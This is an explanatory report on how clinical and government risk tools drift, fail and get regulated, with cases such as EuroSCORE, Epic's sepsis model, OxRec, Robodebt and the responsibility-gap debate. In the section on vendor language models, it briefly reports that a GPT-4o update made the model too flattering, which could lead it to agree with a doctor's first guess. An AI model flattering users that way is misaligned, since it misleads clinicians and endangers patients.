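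*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites research in which changes to measurement procedures disrupted calibration in nine real examples. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its record system in 2008, and one research team found that models built on the old records became much less accurate. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, matched the old codes to the new ones by hand and did not see the same drop in accuracy.

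Finally, the link between signs and outcome may change, as it did when the hospital opened its follow-up clinic. Risk fell, and only the monthly refit accounted for this. NEWS does not give percentages that could become inaccurate, but its instruction to call an emergency team at 7 points is based on a certain level of danger at that score. If treatment improves, the instruction stays the same until a committee revises it.

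### Calibration over years

EuroSCORE, a model with fixed weights fitted to past data, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, so the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. The weights never changed, so the predictions can only have risen because surgeons were recording more risk factors in their patients. Death rates and recorded risk had therefore drifted in opposite directions. A surgical unit with a death rate of 5% would have looked safer than expected in 2011, although its rate was well above the average.

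The same article reports work by Davis and colleagues on kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They fitted several kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, while the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

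If a model still ranks patients correctly and only its percentages are off, a small correction can be enough. Subtracting 1.05 from every EuroSCORE patient's score, before the formula converts it to a probability, would turn a 7.6% risk into 2.8% and leave the order of patients unchanged. This simplest form of recalibration requires estimating only one number, so a few hundred recent cases may be enough. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists more thorough options, such as adding new facts to the model or refitting it entirely. Hospitals seldom choose a full refit first, because a model fitted only to a small set of recent cases may fit the noise in them. QRISK, a British score for heart disease and stroke, is updated yearly on current data.

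Neither simple nor complex models consistently stay accurate longer. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a readmission study in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later years, while boosted trees and random forests gave predictions that were too extreme. In another study from the review, of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression was the badly calibrated method. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, concludes that using few inputs and recalibrating locally do more than a sophisticated design to help a model work across hospitals.

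### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Some changes are too fast for yearly or even monthly updates. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, a fitted model that stays fixed in use, in four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

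Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer patients on the wards. If hospitals had sent home only patients who would not have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these counts do not prove that the model became less accurate. Many of the alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker. Staff still had to respond to them, using procedures designed for bacterial sepsis. NEWS would probably have issued more alerts too, because Covid-19 often raises temperature and breathing rate and lowers oxygen saturation. Refitting the model every month would not have helped much in the first weeks, because nearly all the data would still have come from before the pandemic.

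A hospital can count alerts the same day, but it has to wait for outcomes to check accuracy. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tracks models in several hospitals by AUROC and by the gap between predicted and observed risk. Measuring the gap is essential because the kidney-injury models kept their AUROC for nine years while their predicted risks drifted from the observed ones. The boosted eCART model's AUROC also held steady, but that does not show whether its predicted risks stayed accurate.

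### When a model learns from its own advice

A useful warning changes the outcome it predicts, and the changed outcome enters the data for the next refit. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients of a certain type would die without special attention. The model issues an alert when it estimates a risk of 20% or more. Staff respond to the alerts, and the death rate falls to 15%. The next refit uses only data from this latest period, so the model now estimates a risk of 15% and stops issuing alerts for these patients, and their death rate returns to 30%.

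| Period | Risk given by the updating model | Alerts | Deaths with the updating model | Deaths with a frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 15% | No | 300 | 150 |

After four periods, 900 patients have died with the updating model and 600 with the frozen one. The 15% figure was the correct death rate among patients who had received extra care, but the doctors needed to know the risk without that care.

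The frozen model saves more lives here but looks worse in an audit, because it predicts a 30% risk of death for patients of whom 15% die. An auditor with only these two figures could not tell whether the warnings had prevented deaths or the model had drifted. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* raises this problem for T-MACS, a fixed model that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart attacks. Using T-MACS changes both the patients and the link between signs and outcome, so its measured accuracy can fall.

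Recording who received treatment helps, because the model can then estimate the risk separately for treated and untreated patients. But if staff treat everyone who triggers an alert, the new data contain no untreated patients of that type. The hospital could ignore some alerts at random to see what happens without treatment, but few doctors would accept this. It could also leave flagged patients out of the refit, but their predicted risk would then rest on old data, as it would with a frozen model.

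### Simulations of the loop

Adam and colleagues simulated a feedback loop in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor offers comfort care instead of trying to cure the patient, and the patient dies. When the model is refitted, the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. Without the loop, a model refitted every year did much better than one frozen after 1997, but with the loop it did worse.

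Refitting on the latest year alone was among the worst methods in this simulation, although other researchers had recommended it after the change of record system in 2008. Keeping all the older data slowed the damage. In one test with logistic regression, the AUROC stayed level while the share of survivors the model flagged kept rising, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because the simulated doctors in the main runs believed every prediction. When the doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, false alarms generally grew more slowly.

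Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the loop in the table, where good warnings prevent deaths. They divided intensive-care records into ten intervals, trained a model on one, changed some correctly predicted deaths in the next to survivals, and retrained. Each time, they reset the alert level to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The share of survivors correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%.

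The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. Because the alert level moved with them, the damage was extra false alarms rather than missing alerts. Prevented deaths were one cause. Another was the simulation's assumption that 1% of the patients the model correctly marked as safe would die because staff neglected them, which added deaths that no model could easily predict.

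*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) draws on 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston. Retraining a model once reduced the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged by 9% to 39% of the starting value. A second experiment found a similar problem without retraining any model. The researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then built a new model to predict deaths from the resulting records. The new model's performance on the same measure fell by 8% to 15%. NEWS could have a similar effect because its alerts also prevent deaths, so any model fitted to records from a hospital that uses NEWS would reflect the risks of patients who had already benefited from those alerts.

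Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose doctors had acted on a warning and, separately, adding a marker for them, but neither method fully restored performance. They recommend that hospitals record when staff act on a prediction. Few hospitals do, so nobody knows how large the effect is outside simulations.

Feedback loops also arise outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite a 2018 study of software that sends police to districts according to the crimes discovered there. If two districts have even slightly different crime rates and the software counts only discovered crimes, it eventually sends all the officers to one of them.

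### When repeated refitting settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these loops a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on that model. Each refit chooses the weights with the lowest average penalty ℓ on the data that the previous weights produced:

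θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if a refit on the data it produces returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting approaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

When the model's weights change, the distribution of outcomes changes by at most ε times as much. γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty, so a high γ means that the best weights are clearly better than their neighbours. β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change when the weights or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, each refit moves the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before, so the steps shrink towards zero. Otherwise, refitting can keep changing the model forever.

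In the simplest case, the model predicts one risk and the penalty is the squared error. Then γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1, so a change in the predicted risk must cause a smaller change in the actual risk. Suppose doctors give more care when the predicted risk is higher, and the death rate is 30% minus half the predicted risk, so ε is 0.5. If the first prediction is 30%, the refitted predictions are 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, and they approach 20%.

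An alert threshold violates the condition. In the hospital in the table, raising the prediction from 19.9% to 20.1% halves the death rate, and no value of ε allows a jump like that. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Many hospital tools use thresholds, so the guarantee may fail where a large group of patients has a predicted risk close to the alert level.

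*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proved that refitting settles in more cases when it also uses data from earlier rounds. That would only partly help the hospital in the table. If the hospital averaged all its past data, including one period before the alerts began, the predicted risk would settle near 20%. But the alerts would still switch on and off, running in about two periods out of three, and on average 20% of the patients would die.

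Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can be far from the model with the lowest prediction error once people act on its predictions. Minimising prediction error also does not necessarily minimise deaths. When patients with higher predicted risk receive more care, the stable model predicts a 20% risk and 20% of patients die, so it is perfectly calibrated. A frozen model that keeps predicting 30% is badly calibrated, but only 15% of its patients die.

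### Freezing a medical model or approving its updates

Regulators have to decide whether a manufacturer may change a medical model after they have reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework for such changes in April 2019. In response, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that choosing between locked and adaptive models does not address the main risks, which come from changing patients, changing links between signs and outcomes, and unstable models. They proposed that regulators work with others to continuously monitor how systems perform in practice. EuroSCORE's errors grew while its weights stayed the same, which supports their criticism of locking, and the simulations support their caution about adaptive models. But monitoring has to separate drift from the effects of successful warnings, which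 requires records that most hospitals do not keep.

The FDA addresses this through the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits together with the device. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and the likely effects of the changes. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers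 labelling and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to manage changing models under the new rules. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 plans among 295 devices for 2025, or 10%. The counting methods may differ, but neither count suggests rapid uptake. Another study, covering 2023 to 2025 and described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

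An update made under a plan can have little effect on accuracy. One example is the second version of Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The update added a new type of neural network and took account of age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases, up from 34, and gave 26 false alarms, down from 29, but both differences could be due to chance.

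The plan required the company to rule out a loss of ten percentage points in either measure, so a slightly less accurate version could also have passed. Because the comparison is with the version the FDA originally authorised, small losses cannot build up unnoticed over many updates. However, the developers trained the new network on the same group of patients as the first version and tested it on cases from 2005 to 2018, so the test does not measure drift since then. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

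Fibresolve's weights do not change between versions, so it remains a fixed fitted model, although its update plan allows new versions to be released faster. Such a plan permits updates but does not guarantee that a manufacturer will make them when accuracy falls. A fixed tool can stay in use long after its data are out of date, as happened with OxRec, the Dutch probation service's reoffending score.

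Other regulators are considering the same approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for adopting change plans. The EU's AI Act has its own provisions for systems that keep learning. The US FDA's priorities for 2026 include guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

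### Language models that change without the user's consent

Vendors sometimes replace a rented language model without notice. They can also alter its standing instructions or safety filters, which changes the answers even though the model and the hospital's own software stay the same.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so users could not assume that a vendor's models would all change in the same direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. In a hospital, a change like that could make a model more likely to agree with a doctor's first guess, and ordinary tests of medical knowledge might not detect it.

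Stronger models have long since replaced these, but the practical problem is the same. An updating model at least adjusts to the hospital's own patients, whereas a vendor's new version may be better on average but worse at one hospital's task. Many vendors let customers stay on a specific version, which postpones the change until the vendor retires that version. A hospital can also keep a set of past cases with known answers and run them through the model regularly, several times each because the model's answers vary. A sudden drop in accuracy would show that something had changed, even if the vendor announced nothing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

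## How do errors arise in each kind of tool, and who finds them?

Drift makes a sound tool worse over time, but other errors are present from the start. Someone may copy a number wrongly into the software, write a rule that conflicts with the law, or fit a model to misleading records. In two well-documented cases, errors in non-learning tools were simple enough to prove with a calculator but still lasted for years, about seven in a Dutch reoffending score and about four in an Australian debt scheme. These cases only partly support a common argument for non-learning tools, including Gárate and colleagues' antibiotic system, that such errors are easy to trace.

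### The faults in OxRec

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to reoffend within one or two years. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 and used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about things such as age, earlier violence, work and drug use, and the software adds up the weights of the answers and converts the total into percentages. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, lists the risk of any reoffending within two years as low if it is below 30% and high if it is 50% or more. For violent reoffending the limits are 10% and 30%.

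Researchers at Oxford University estimated OxRec's weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, and published the weights and formulas. The weights are fixed, and the probation service disputes that OxRec is AI in the legal sense.

In 2025 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the probation service's software. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026), describes three faults in the code, all dating from 2018. The most serious was that the software applied the formula for detained people to those who were not detained, and vice versa. This made the estimated risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also treated anyone held for less than six months as not detained, but for that group the two faults cancelled out, because the first fault gave them the formula for detained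 people. Finally, the weight for drug problems in the general reoffending score was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The wrong weight looks trivial, but it could change a person's category. OxRec comes from a Cox model, which in its standard form calculates

risk = 1 − S^(e^score)

where S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend in the period. Lowering the score by 0.059 reduces the rate of reoffending in the formula by about 6%. A drug user whose risk should have been 50% would then receive 48%, which is medium instead of high.

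Other errors came from the way the probation service adapted the model. It left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and instead gave every client 30.75% of the weight for that factor, the share of Swedish prisoners with such a background. It also left out severe mental illness, for which it had no data, so the software underestimates the risk for clients with psychosis. Of the 13 remaining facts, 11 are defined differently from the original model. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for children. A fitting procedure sets all the weights together, so changing a few definitions can make every weight slightly wrong.

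A test before the launch had already revealed some of these problems. The AUROC was 0.68 on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high. The developers recalibrated the model, which corrected the average predicted risk but kept the Swedish weights. The probation service could have refitted the model with the data it gathered after 2018 but never did.

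### What the 21% figure means

To estimate the combined effect of the errors, the Inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice. It used the published model with its Dutch correction first, then the probation service's version, with the swapped formulas, the wrong weights and the two missing facts.

| Result of the simulation | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
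|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate, percentage points | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Average overestimate, percentage points | 6.2 | 0.8 |

The percentage was wrong for every combination, but the risk category changed in only about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. An error of average size would have moved a suspect from 27% to 33%, and so from low to medium risk. Violent reoffending was less affected because its two formulas are more alike.

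The methods annex describes no weighting by how common each combination is. A type of client whom officers see every week counts as much as one they may never meet, so 21% is a share of combinations, not of people. The share of real clients who received the wrong category could be 5% or 40%, depending on how many of them the affected combinations describe.

The missing weighting also makes it hard to tell whether the tool underestimated or overestimated risk more often. In the simulation, the risk of general reoffending was too low for 75% of combinations. But three of the four detention lengths an officer can enter are six months or longer, and the swap lowered the risk for people detained that long. The real caseload also includes suspects and convicted people who never went to prison, so overestimates may have been much more common in practice than in the simulation.

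News of the report often overstated this result. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), refers to wrong assessments in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time. However, the simulation compared predictions only with what the published model would have predicted, not with actual reoffending. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the member of parliament Struijs asked about the quarter, and Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied with the 21% and 6% figures. Even these figures include the effects of both the two missing facts and the programming faults, and they leave out any effect of the changed definitions.

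### Seven years without detection

OxRec's results went to the client, the prosecutor and the judge, and the Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention them. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that one of OxRec's inputs, a neighbourhood score, could lead to ethnic profiling. He was criticising the model's design, which was public, but the swap was in the probation service's code. Publishing a formula lets outsiders check the formula, but not the software that is supposed to apply it. The Algorithm Register has the same limitation. Its entry, last changed four days after the Inspectorate's report came out, describes the weights as scientifically based and does not mention the faults.

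Probation officers would have struggled to notice the swap. The software showed them the percentages but not the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. They often never learn whether a client reoffends, and a risk of 33% looks as plausible as one of 27%. Calculating an invented prisoner's score by hand and comparing it with the software's result would probably have exposed the swap, but the Inspectorate found that the software had been tested too little to catch it. It also found no periodic validation, and no single person or body in charge of the tools.

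The training encouraged officers to trust the score. An internal podcast told them not to disregard OxRec, saying their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought a client was medium risk, when OxRec rated the client low risk, could check whether the score was one or two points below the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly, but the average error was larger than that margin.

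Other training material told officers that they could depart from the score if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgement matched OxRec in 78% of cases. Nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same judgement without it, but the software asked for their final judgement immediately after showing the score, which may have drawn them towards it. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed gave OxRec the same weight as their own estimate, and said that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. In the other 22% of cases, officers might have consistently rated prisoners higher than OxRec did, and other clients lower. That pattern would have pointed to the swap, but the probation service had no routine evaluation that would have looked for it.

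The Inspectorate reported its first findings in July 2025, and the probation service corrected the most serious fault, the swap, that autumn. But it kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026 because, according to Struijs and Van Bruggen, it needed time to prepare new working arrangements. It plans to check the software completely before using the tool again.

The past advice cannot be corrected. In its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the government explains that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with the correct score. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary answered that there were no proven cases of people receiving harsher punishments because of the algorithms.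 That is weak reassurance if such cases cannot be identified. DutchNews.nl reported that the probation service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely.

The Inspectorate also examined three hand-written rule tools that the probation service uses for male sex offenders: Static-99R, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007. Officers add up whole points and can see the points for each answer. The code contained no faults, but the software does not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one of the tools. Stable-2007 and Acute-2007 are not known to have been tested on Dutch offenders. "High risk" starts at 19.6% on Static-99R, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. Officers see only the label, so they can misread the result even when they add the points correctly.

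### A simple rule that was wrong

OxRec's formula was sound, but programmers applied it wrongly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, the software worked as designed, but the rule itself was wrong. Robodebt was a hand-written rule tool, and it went beyond advice, because for much of that time it could raise a debt without an official checking the case. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, although by law the benefit depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Anyone who could not explain the difference could receive a demand for money.

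A hypothetical benefit illustrates the error. It pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then loses the job and claims $600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
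|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit on those earnings | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Averaging can also miss a real debt. A person who is on the benefit all year and earns an undeclared $300 every second fortnight receives $975 too much. Their income averages $150 a fortnight, which is just within the limit, so the software finds no debt.

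People who received Robodebt letters could often see the mistake, because they knew when they had worked. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and traced how it had persisted despite repeated warnings. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the letters went out, that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention this. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled the office about the legal position. An outside law firm concluded in 2018 that the practice was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

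Tribunal members also rejected averaged debts from 2017 onwards. Their decisions were private and applied only to the individual case, and the department did not file an appeal that would have led to a public ruling. People contesting a debt had to find payslips that could be several years old. Before the scheme, officials had usually asked employers for these records. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. That court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

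The rule was as simple as dividing by 26, and many people understood the error, but they could not stop the scheme. The people with the power to stop it had reasons not to, including the savings the government had already put in its budget.

### Errors in what a model has learned

The problem with Epic's first sepsis model was less visible because its code did what the developers intended and no law prescribed the correct answer. Only a comparison with patient outcomes could show how poor its warnings were. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

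The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the company's figures. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the cases it flagged were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

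Nurses could see that many alerts were false, but they got no alert for the patients the model missed. Many of its correct alerts also came late. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It dropped to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, almost chance, when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors request when they suspect infection. The model's predictions apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected infection, as well as on signs of the disease itself.

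Epic's model was a logistic regression, about as readable in form as OxRec, but outsiders could not inspect its weights because Epic had not published it. With full access, they might have become suspicious of inputs such as antibiotic orders, but only outcome data could have shown how much those inputs distorted the results.

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was harder to read. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to investigate. It consisted of 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. The effect of each fact depended on the others, so no single weight in the model stood for being a woman or speaking poor Dutch. The model had learned from 12,707 earlier investigations. Investigations find fraud only among the people investigators choose to examine, so a model trained on such records can reproduce the investigators'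 choices.

Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes how journalists obtained the model and its training data after a long series of freedom-of-information requests. They ran the model on real records and on invented people, varying selected characteristics to see how the score changed. Women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch tended to receive higher scores, and the model did little better than choosing people at random. Some inputs had lost their meaning before they reached the model. For instance, if a caseworker had commented on a person's appearance, the data recorded only that a comment existed, not whether it was favourable.

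### What readability adds

| Tool | Error | How it came to light | Time to detection | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec (fixed fitted model) | Swapped formulas and a wrong weight | Comparison of the code with the published model | About 7 years | A government inspectorate |
| Robodebt (hand-written rule tool) | Yearly income spread evenly over fortnights | Legal advice, payslips and a court case | Known before launch, but about 4 years until it stopped | Government lawyers, then recipients and tribunal members |
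| Epic's first sepsis model (fixed fitted model) | Missed cases and late or false alerts | Comparison with patient outcomes | About 2.5 years from the first Michigan data to publication | Researchers at a hospital that used it |
| Rotterdam's fraud model (fixed fitted model) | Higher scores for some groups and little accuracy | An audit, then tests on real and invented people | About 4 years to the audit and 6 to the tests | The city's audit office, then journalists |

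The OxRec and Robodebt errors were easy to prove because both systems were readable. Once the Inspectorate could compare the OxRec code with the published study, there was no reasonable dispute about whether 0.512 was the right weight. The code's version history also dated the faults to 2018. The errors were simpler to fix, too. The probation service could switch two formulas back, whereas Epic had to build a new model and Rotterdam abandoned its model.

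Part of this advantage comes from size. OxRec has so few possible combinations of answers that a computer can try them all, and the same is true of a short list of hand-written rules. Even if each of the Rotterdam model's 315 facts had only two possible values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ combinations, so testers can only sample them.

Errors came to light sooner when someone had both the facts to check a result and a reason to do so. Robodebt's recipients could check a debt against their own past payslips, and they began to object almost at once. A risk score is a prediction that no single case can refute. If a client with a 33% risk never reoffends, that is no evidence against OxRec, since two in three such people would be expected not to reoffend. Finding an error in a score requires outcome data on many people or access to the code, and the people it affects have neither.

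The Inspectorate therefore recommends that the probation service check its software after every change, validate its tools periodically on its own clients, and report on progress every six months. For OxRec, the software check would take little effort. Validation takes longer because the outcomes may not be known until two years after the prediction.

Even published flaws may not get fixed. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to identify parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. In May 2025 the national audit office reported serious flaws, including that fraud investigators could read the notes from conversations with these parents. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

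## Who is responsible for an error, and how much control must that person have?

Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether anyone is to blame for the mistakes of machines that learn. The argument that nobody is to blame is strongest for an updating model that nobody checks between refits. Someone could usually have found out what a hand-written rule tool or a fixed fitted model would do, but the blame may fall on a nurse or an officer who had no way to find out. EU law avoids part of the question by making manufacturers pay for some kinds of harm even if nobody was at fault.

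### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause harm for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. The operator of a machine meets this condition while the machine works as its manual describes. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
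3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it works by, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does, and nobody else had more control.

The manual gives operators control by telling them what to expect. The same understanding applies to a candle, although it needs no written manual. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

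One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It may be possible to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but that proof does not apply to any particular wait. Matthias adds that society cannot simply give up such machines, because fixed programs are too simple for many of the tasks.

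A manufacturer might still know how often its lifts perform badly. Matthias argues that this is not enough, because a statistic does not guarantee against a particular error. That objection is hard to accept for decision-support systems, since none of them offers such a guarantee. A hospital that set NEWS to warn at 3 points, knowing the Beijing results, would expect about nine in ten warnings to be false. It could not predict which ones, but it would be responsible for accepting that rate.

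### Where the argument applies

Matthias largely exempts hand-written rules from his argument, because people can inspect and correct rules that a program stores as explicit statements, and because the programmer is always responsible for an error in an ordinary program. Anyone with the NEWS chart, for example, can work out in advance what any patient would score.

But people can fail to know things they could easily have found out. Nobody at the probation service noticed the swapped formulas in OxRec, for example. Matthias's first premise requires actual knowledge, so by that standard nobody was responsible for the OxRec error, even though it had nothing to do with learning. Yet Matthias excuses the lift manufacturer for a different reason, that it *could not* have predicted the wait. If responsibility depends on what people could and should have known, somebody was responsible for the OxRec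 error, and somebody is also responsible for many of the errors that learning systems make. Much of the later debate depends on the difference between these two standards.

A fixed fitted model may be harder to understand. Matthias describes a trained neural network as a black box because testers can observe its output on examples but cannot see directly what it has learned or failed to learn. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish models that are too large for anyone to work through in practice from models that nobody could understand even in principle.

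Even if a model is opaque, freezing its weights means that the version its operators test is the version they use, so they can learn how often it is wrong and for which groups. They can repeat the test when conditions change. Another of Matthias's examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, depends on this kind of knowledge. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Nothing in the example requires the system to keep learning after installation. Matthias excuses the programmer because the system's limits were known beforehand, but a clinic that knows those limits can make an informed decision about whether to use the system, and can answer for that decision.

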